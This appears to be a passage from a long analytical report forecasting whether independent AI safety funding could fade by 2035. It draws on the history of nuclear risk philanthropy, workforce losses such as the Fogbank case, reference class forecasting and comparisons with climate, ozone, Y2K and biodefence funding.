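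More than 130 others had already left by accepting an offer to resign with pay, according to Press Enterprise's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries*. With the 27, they made up about 9 percent of the federal staff. The model's field loses that share in an ordinary year, but this agency lost it within weeks, and the people who accept such offers are often those with the most experience or the best prospects elsewhere. When the agency paid people to leave in the early 2000s, government watchdogs warned of gaps in its skills.

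Even firings reversed within a day can deter people from working in a field. In NPR's *Trump firings cause chaos at agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons* (2025), employees said nobody knew who still had a job. One said the work was specialised, stressful and not especially well paid, and asked, "why would anybody want to take these jobs?" Most of these people worked on the arsenal rather than on reducing risk, but the agency's nonproliferation office recruits from the same small pool of physicists and engineers.

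The Energy Department's office for cleaning up nuclear waste shows what a rapid cut does to a technical workforce, although cleanup isn't nuclear risk reduction. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that the office's staff fell from 1,272 to 856 in two years, with 409 people leaving in fiscal year 2025 alone. At the model's attrition rate of 8 percent a year, a workforce with no hiring would take nearly five years to shrink by the same share.

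The office had 19 nuclear engineers at the end of that year, after 14 had left. More than a third of its remaining staff can retire by 2030. It planned to hire about 174 people in fiscal year 2026, fewer than half the total number of staff who had left, and was reconsidering how many it needs. If it lowers that number, some vacancies will be eliminated without being filled. At the Hanford site in Washington state, new staff have struggled to make up for the loss of their predecessors' knowledge (Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 37 No. 20*).

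The losses at the State Department are harder to measure. In 2025 the department planned to merge its two bureaus for arms control and nonproliferation, with fewer staff, according to Arms Control Today's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Garamendi (2025) cited reports that both bureaus had lost expert leaders. After layoffs that July, The Steady State (2025), a group of former national security officials, wrote that nobody with the experience to guide American work in international disarmament talks would remain. Both sources were critics of the administration, and neither gave the number of experts lost.

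Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, argued that the cuts made outside experts more important (*Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?*, 2025). He had an interest in saying so, but the problem is real. In the 1980s, universities and think tanks could take in officials who left the government. In 2025, those organisations were short of money while the government was cutting expert staff, so more of the people who lost their jobs probably left the field.

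American science agencies lost close to 118,000 staff between September 2024 and February 2026, about 14 percent of the total. Max Stier of the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that promotes the civil service, called this a "generational loss" and said that nobody could turn such expertise on and off like a light switch (Federal News Network's *Federal science agencies facing a ‘generational loss,’ nonprofit says* (2026)).

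### Fogbank

In a well-known case, the US nuclear weapons program lost knowledge of how to make one of its materials when the people who made it left. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some American warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it from the mid-1970s until 1989. When the government decided around 2000 to refurbish the W76, it had kept few records of the process, and nearly everyone who had worked on it had retired or moved on.

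Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process as well as they could reconstruct it, but the material came out wrong. They eventually found that one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the finished product needed, and that modern purification was removing it. The first workers hadn't known the impurity mattered, so even complete records might have left it out. The problem delayed the refurbished warheads by about a year and cost some $69 million.

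Fogbank is an extreme case because it was secret and only one plant made it, whereas most knowledge about arms control is in books, treaties and the memories of people in several countries. It also shows that money can recover lost expertise when a government needs it badly enough. The United States was willing to pay $69 million for one ingredient of a warhead, more than private donors gave to the whole nuclear risk field in 2021.

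### The AI safety workforce

Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who has tracked the size of the field, counted about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety in September 2025, up from his estimate of 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, such as policy. His count includes teams at AI companies but probably misses many academics who don't call their work AI safety, and an updated count for late 2026 would almost certainly be higher.

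The field currently lacks people more than money, so a moderate fall in funding might eliminate few jobs at first. Manifund's $1.85 billion for 2026 works out to nearly $1.7 million for each person McAleese counted, although some of that money is for other causes and donors don't pay the companies' own researchers.

New researchers can qualify much faster than nuclear experts did. Many already know machine learning from a degree or a job. They then join a short programme such as MATS, which is based in Berkeley and pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months. MATS trained more than 400 people in its first four years, roughly as many as Harvard's centre had in 25. BlueDot Impact runs shorter courses for more people, and some AI companies run their own fellowships. But the people with enough expertise to lead a research group or write a credible investigation of an AI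 company have usually spent years in the field.

After training, researchers go to AI companies, independent nonprofits, universities or government institutes, and they move easily among them. Paul Christiano ran a team at OpenAI, left to found the Alignment Research Center, and in 2024 became head of safety at the US government's AI testing institute. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. The companies usually pay more than nonprofits and also offer shares, so independent groups rely partly on people who want to work outside a company.

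If donors cut back, they would probably cut training places first, because they can offer fewer fellowships the next year without breaking contracts or dismissing anyone. MATS and BlueDot rely heavily on the same few donors as the rest of the field, so a decision by Coefficient could reduce both the number of newcomers and the number of jobs available to them.

Independent groups would lose people next, as their two- and three-year grants ran out. Companies would offer the more senior people jobs before then, and some would accept early to avoid being the last to leave a group that was running out of money.

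A count of AI safety researchers could easily miss this. Suppose there are 100 researchers, half in companies and half in independent groups. Donors halve their support, 25 independent researchers lose their jobs, and companies hire 15 of them to do safety work. The total falls by only a tenth, but the number who can criticise any of the companies without criticising their own employer falls by half. Only three outside researchers went to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, so losing even a few such people could end this kind of work.

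### Skills that other employers want

A researcher who can find dangerous behaviour in an AI model can also find faults in a product, and thousands of firms would pay for that skill. Far fewer would pay for expertise in missile treaties, which suggests that AI safety would lose people faster than the nuclear field did. If funding halved and 20 percent of AI safety researchers left each year, the field would have 66 researchers after five years for every 100 it started with, and 55 after ten. At the 8 percent rate, it would have 83 after five years.

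The reply is that portable skills also make it easier to come back. A nuclear analyst who retrains as a teacher loses touch with the subject, while a safety researcher who spends five years at an AI company may come back knowing more than before. The model gives this some support. If donors restored the money in year ten, the 20 percent field would have 85 experts in year 15 and 95 in year 20, compared with 81 and 88 in the 8 percent field.

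The AI safety field recovered from the collapse of FTX, nearly tripling in the next three years by McAleese's counts. But ChatGPT was drawing people in at the same time, and nobody has published a count of how many of the new arrivals were experienced people returning. A field that recovered by recruiting beginners would have as many people as before but less experience.

Faster turnover speeds recovery only if people keep arriving at the old rate, and researchers who have moved to companies may not want to return. They may have shares they would lose by leaving, or have come to see the company's side. Former employees can also be less free to speak. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel the shares of former staff who criticised the company. It dropped those terms only after they became public.

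Some of the same wealth could bring people back. Once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares, a researcher who sells a few million dollars' worth will no longer need a donor to pay their salary. A few dozen such people could keep independent research going when grants are scarce. The nuclear field had no such group, because its experts never got rich from arms control.

Returning researchers would still need somewhere to work. A group that investigates AI companies needs computing power, legal advice and a good enough reputation that companies will give it access. If the existing groups closed during a funding shortage, returning researchers would have to rebuild all of this while the companies kept releasing new models.

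## From one historical case to a forecast

The history of nuclear risk funding shows several ways a field can lose its money and its people. The usual method for turning these into a probability that AI safety funding will fade requires many past cases.

### How reference class forecasting works

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, argued that people rely mostly on the inside view, even when their evidence about the case at hand is thin. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction in five steps. The forecaster picks a class of similar cases, estimates the average and spread of their outcomes, makes a guess about the present case, judges how well such guesses usually predict, and pulls the guess towards the class average:

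forecast = class average + r × (guess − class average)

Here r ranges from 0, if such guesses are useless, to 1, if they are always right. Suppose a publisher expects a novel to sell 30,000 copies, similar novels sell 8,000 on average, and r is 0.25. The forecast is then 8,000 + 0.25 × 22,000, or 13,500 copies.

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a tool for public works. In *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006), he reports that rail projects cost 44.7 percent more than forecast on average, with a standard deviation of 38.4 points. A planner with a £200 million estimate for a new line should therefore expect to spend about £289 million, even without knowing what will go wrong. If overruns follow a normal distribution, a budget of about £354 million would be enough four times out of five.

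Flyvbjerg also retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed they would finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished after eight years.

Reference class forecasting has a mixed record. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found that the method often beat conventional estimates, for example on 420 public buildings in Turkey. Iceland's road administration already made good forecasts, so it had little reason to adopt the method. In one comparison, the method did better than the alternatives only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Applied to 57 hydropower dams financed by the World Bank, it would have stopped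 some bad projects but also some good ones.

Cost forecasts also err in a known direction, so they are easy to correct. Nobody knows whether funding forecasts tend to be too high or too low, since a charity can raise money by warning of a collapse and a grantmaker can attract staff by promising growth.

### Why one case gives no base rate

Suppose a forecaster has no idea how often fields fade and considers every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. Seeing one field fade raises the forecaster's best guess from 50 to 67 percent, but the true rate could still plausibly be from 22 to 97 percent (a 90 percent interval). With 20 cases, half of which faded, the interval would narrow to about 33 to 67 percent.

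Even the move to 67 percent assumes that the forecaster picked the case at random. People compare AI safety with nuclear risk partly because nuclear funding shrank, and a case chosen for its outcome is almost no evidence of how common that outcome is.

It isn't certain that nuclear funding faded by a strict test, such as a fall of at least half. The three-year average of Manifold's totals fell 48 percent, though the decline probably exceeded half after MacArthur left.

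Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasting problems are "essentially unique", such as predicting demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia. They suggested switching to a quantity that can be compared across cases. For example, percentage cost overruns are easier to compare across unrelated technologies than the costs themselves. Similarly, measuring funding as a share of its own peak puts a field that receives $50 million a year on the same scale as one that receives $6 billion.

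Part of the AI safety question has a proper reference class. A forecaster can compare Anthropic's share price with the 32 very large stock market listings in the Truist study that Ya Libnan reports. The study doesn't cover how donors behave after a listing, so predicting that requires a comparison with other causes that people funded because they feared a disaster.

### Five other fields

**Climate philanthropy** has lasted and grown. Foundation giving to cut emissions reached $6 billion in 2024, more than double the 2020 total and at least 65 percent higher after inflation, according to Menon and Dooley's *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (2026). ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) puts the 2024 total, including gifts from individuals, at $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion, about 2.1 percent of all giving worldwide. Early signs suggest that funding held up in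 2025.

Climate giving rose unevenly. It was flat in 2022, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and estimates of large gifts from individuals fell. ClimateWorks makes climate grants and wants donors to see momentum, but a doubling is too large to be explained by favorable presentation. Climate funding probably lasted because the danger is visible every summer and because a large industry now shares the goal. Investors put $2.2 trillion into clean energy in 2025.

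Funding for **ozone protection** also lasted. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries then set up a fund to help poorer ones comply, and they pay into it according to a formula. Its budget was $240 million for 1991 to 1993 and is $965 million for 2024 to 2026, about 80 percent more after inflation. The budget lost roughly two fifths of its real value from the late 1990s to the early 2010s. It grew again after governments agreed in 2016 to phase down another group of chemicals, which gave the fund a new task.

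**The year 2000 computer problem** is the clearest case of funding ending. Many older programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that the United States spent about $100 billion on repairs. Nearly all of that spending stopped in 2000, and the Senate closed its special committee on the problem that February. Few people would call the decline a mistake, because the work had a deadline and was finished. AI safety would resemble this case only if the danger were confined to a short transition.

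**US biodefence** has kept some of the funding it gained after the 2001 anthrax attacks. Letters containing anthrax killed five people that autumn, and Congress raised civilian biodefence spending from under $1 billion a year to several billion. In 2004 it set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs for a national stockpile. That programme received about $825 million in 2024, slightly less in real terms than its original yearly average. But federal grants to help states prepare for health emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $735 million in 2023, a loss of more than half after inflation. Stockpiled vaccines expire and need replacing, and their manufacturers lobby for the budget, while county health departments have less influence.

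Pandemic preparedness lost much of its money within a few years, even though COVID-19 had killed more than seven million people by official counts. In 2022 the Biden administration asked Congress for $88 billion over five years and did not get it. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad, but the international fund set up that year opened with about $1.6 billion in pledges. In 2025 the US health department cancelled about $500 million of vaccine projects. Funding fell partly because most of the earlier money had come from emergency laws that expired, many voters were angry about how governments had handled the pandemic, and vaccines had made the disease much less deadly.

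Three of these six fields, including nuclear risk, faded if biodefence counts as having lasted. That is a rate of 50 percent, but it depends heavily on how much weight each case gets. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a variant of the method that gives extra weight to the most similar cases. The rate rises to 63 percent if nuclear risk counts three times and the others once, and falls to 38 percent if climate counts three times instead.

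AI safety funding resembles nuclear risk funding in that it depends on a few donors and pays outsiders to check governments and powerful organisations. AI safety resembles climate in that the danger is growing along with a large industry, and new incidents keep it in the news. The biggest difference from climate is that the clean energy industry profits when emissions fall, whereas AI companies don't reliably profit when outsiders find faults in their models. Nuclear risk is therefore the better guide to funding for independent scrutiny, and climate is perhaps the better guide to total spending.

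### The nuclear conditions applied to AI

| Condition | Effect on nuclear funding | Does it hold for AI safety in late 2026? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news makes the danger seem past | Eroded it | No | Most of the year's news has been alarming |
| Donors doubt that their grants work | Eroded it | Unclear | Prevention is as hard to measure as it was for nuclear war |
| One donor supplies a third or more of private money | Eroded it when the donor left | Yes | Coefficient Giving supplies about 38 to 54 percent |
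| That donor has set an end date | Eroded it | Unclear | Moskovitz and Tuna plan to give away most of their fortune in their lifetimes |
| Major donors hold a few volatile shares | Eroded it after 2001 | Yes | More of the money will soon come from AI shares |
| Too few newcomers replace departing experts | Eroded the field's capacity | No | The workforce nearly tripled from 2022 to 2025 |
| Public money has a law and local allies behind it | Sustained it | No | The EU office has a law, but no AI body has allies like those of the weapons laboratories |
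| Countries owe dues by formula | Sustained it | No | Only the EU office benefits, and indirectly |
| The task recurs every year | Sustained it | Yes | Each new model needs testing |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake because the conditions don't matter equally, and a list drawn from one field can include conditions that were present but made no difference.

The other fields support some of the table's rows. Ozone protection had dues, and the vaccine stockpile had allies and a recurring task. Pandemic preparedness also had a recurring task, since new viruses keep appearing, but it lost its funding. A recurring task therefore seems to protect a budget only if someone influential would suffer from a cut. By that standard, the AI security institutes are poorly protected, and private donors' convictions matter more.

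### A forecast to alter

The question to forecast is whether AI safety spending in 2035, excluding spending by AI companies, will be less than half its highest level in any earlier year, after adjusting for inflation. Because the comparison is with the highest earlier year, a boom followed by a bust would count.

Gifts from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's founders and employees count as non-company money, but grants from the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund don't, because Anthropic owns the fund. The forecast also needs to use one data series throughout. Chuzeville's model starts from $220 million of strictly defined AI safety funding in 2025, whereas Manifund's broader total for that year is $566 million. Taking the peak from Manifund and the later figure from Chuzeville's definition would show a 61 percent fall even if no donor had cut a grant.

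The table divides the future into four scenarios and gives the probability of each, and the chance that spending fades if it happens. A future that fits two scenarios counts only under the one that affects funding most.

| Scenario | Probability | Chance of a fade in it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress stays fast | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| Progress plateaus or AI shares crash | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.150 |
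| People believe the problem is solved | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| Legal duties replace donors' money | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.038 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.31 |

The eight inputs are round numbers that illustrate the calculation. They are not estimates, and no data set or survey supports them. The total of 31 percent is only as reliable as these inputs, so readers should use their own numbers.

Moving 0.15 of probability from the plateau to fast progress lowers the total to 23 percent. The change is the amount moved times the difference between the two scenarios' chances, 0.15 × (0.10 − 0.60), or −7.5 points. Unless a reader changes the chances in the table, the total must lie between the lowest and highest of them, 10 and 60 percent, however the reader divides the probability among the scenarios.

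| Change to the inputs | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Move 0.15 from plateau or crash to fast progress | 23% |
| Move 0.15 from fast progress to plateau or crash | 38% |
| Raise the chance of a fade under fast progress from 0.10 to 0.30 | 40% |
| Raise the chance of a fade after a plateau or crash from 0.60 to 0.80 | 36% |

The chance of a fade under fast progress matters most, because that scenario has the most weight. An estimate of 10 percent may be too low, because outside money can vanish during a boom, even if donors are richer and the danger is more obvious. OpenAI's nonprofit reported $51 million of expenses in 2018 and $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, and that company took over most of the work, so the 94 percent fall in the nonprofit's spending was a poor measure of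 how much AI research was going on.

Funding could also fade in good times because of a political backlash. In *The Flood*, a commentary on AI politics, Leicht warns that a rush of money through a few advocacy groups could provoke opponents and damage the whole cause. He notes that heavy spending by industry has already made some candidates avoid talking about AI. After a backlash, donors might retreat to less contentious subjects.

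In the earlier example, AI donors gave $6.84 billion a year and other donors $1.6 billion. If a crash left the other donors' giving unchanged, the AI donors would have to cut theirs by about 62 percent to reduce the total by more than half. If the others also cut by a fifth, 57 percent would be enough. The timing of a crash also matters a good deal. A crash in 2027 might not count as a fade, because most of Anthropic's shareholders would not yet have sold any shares and the peak would still be close to the 2026 level. A crash in 2029 would leave six years for the money to recover. The worst time would be around 2033, when by Chuzeville's model the field would finally be able to spend all the money available.

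For *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked roughly five people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One replied that the estimate from Claude, Anthropic's model, was 10 percent and that they would have guessed higher. If the chance were 10 percent in every two-year period, the chance of at least one such crash by the end of 2035 would be about 38 percent (1 − 0.9^4.5). That is above the table's 25 percent, but the table's scenario requires the crash to still be affecting funding in 2035.

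These are casual remarks from mid-October, before Anthropic went public. Chen also suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn have large financial stakes in AI. If so, it is less safe to assume that other donors would keep giving as much. Another commenter suggested that a crash might matter less because money would be "worth much less in that world", presumably because slower AI progress would leave more time. That affects whether a fade would be harmful, but not whether it would happen.

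If people come to believe the AI safety problem is solved, the estimated chance that funding fades is 50%, whether or not they are right. The closest nuclear parallel is the Soviet collapse, after which some donors stayed and others left. Records are too incomplete to show whether total giving halved.

Legal duties get a lower chance because laws that replace donors' money also create public spending. A regulator has to hire people, and their salaries count as non-company money, although the audits that companies buy do not. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving has described philanthropy as paying for public goods until regulators are ready, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). On that view, some withdrawal by donors would be a success. It would still count as a fade if the law secured money only for compliance checks and donors stopped funding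 everything else.

A reader who puts some trust in the six fields can combine their 50 percent rate with the 31 percent from the scenarios. With r set at 0.5, Kahneman and Tversky's formula gives 0.50 + 0.5 × (0.31 − 0.50), or about 40 percent. A reader who thinks scenarios are nearly useless over nine years might set r at 0.2, which gives 46 percent. The choice of r is also a judgement, and six hand-picked fields are a weak basis for the 50 percent rate.

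### What should move the inputs

Yearly totals give poor warning. MacArthur put a time limit on its nuclear programme in 2015, and private nuclear giving went on rising until 2018. Funders' plans, the prices of the shares they hold and the laws under debate should move earlier than the totals do. These signs would justify changing particular numbers in the table:

- Anthropic's share price, once founders and employees can sell. Prospective buyers had valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after a sharp market fall on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Swings of that size are normal for such a company, so only a fall of more than 60 percent from the $83 listing price, lasting a year or so, should add much weight to the crash scenario.
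- The wider market for technology shares. The Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11 percent from early October by the day Anthropic listed, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A deep fall would hit older technology fortunes as well as AI ones, and would raise the chance of a fade within the crash scenario.
- Sales of AI shares by donors. If the founders and the OpenAI Foundation sell shares and buy a broad mix of investments, the 0.60 should come down, because a crash would then cost them less.
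- Grants that the OpenAI Foundation has actually paid. It pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience in October 2025, and Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it gave away about $7.6 million in 2024. A published list of safety grants in the hundreds of millions would make Coefficient's departure easier to survive.
- Any end date, change of president or narrower goal at Coefficient Giving. Any of these should raise the chance of a fade in every scenario, including fast progress.
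- The rate of AI progress. Two years in which Epoch AI's index rose at less than half its recent rate would justify moving weight from fast progress to the plateau.
- A company's claim to have solved alignment, and how donors react. Weight should move to the third scenario if they cut grants before independent researchers have tested the claim.
- Federal law in the United States. Leicht describes a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages by two members of the House, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would make the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI national, fund the government's testing centre and override many state laws. Its passage would add weight to the legal scenario. If the law also paid for independent research, the 0.25 should fall.
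- The number of people choosing grants. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed in March that there were 30 to 60 of them worldwide. If that number grows slowly, much of the new money will stay unspent, the peak will be lower and a fall to half of it will be less likely.
- Places on training programmes such as MATS and BlueDot, which donors would probably cut first. Two smaller intakes in a row might be the earliest public sign that money is tightening.
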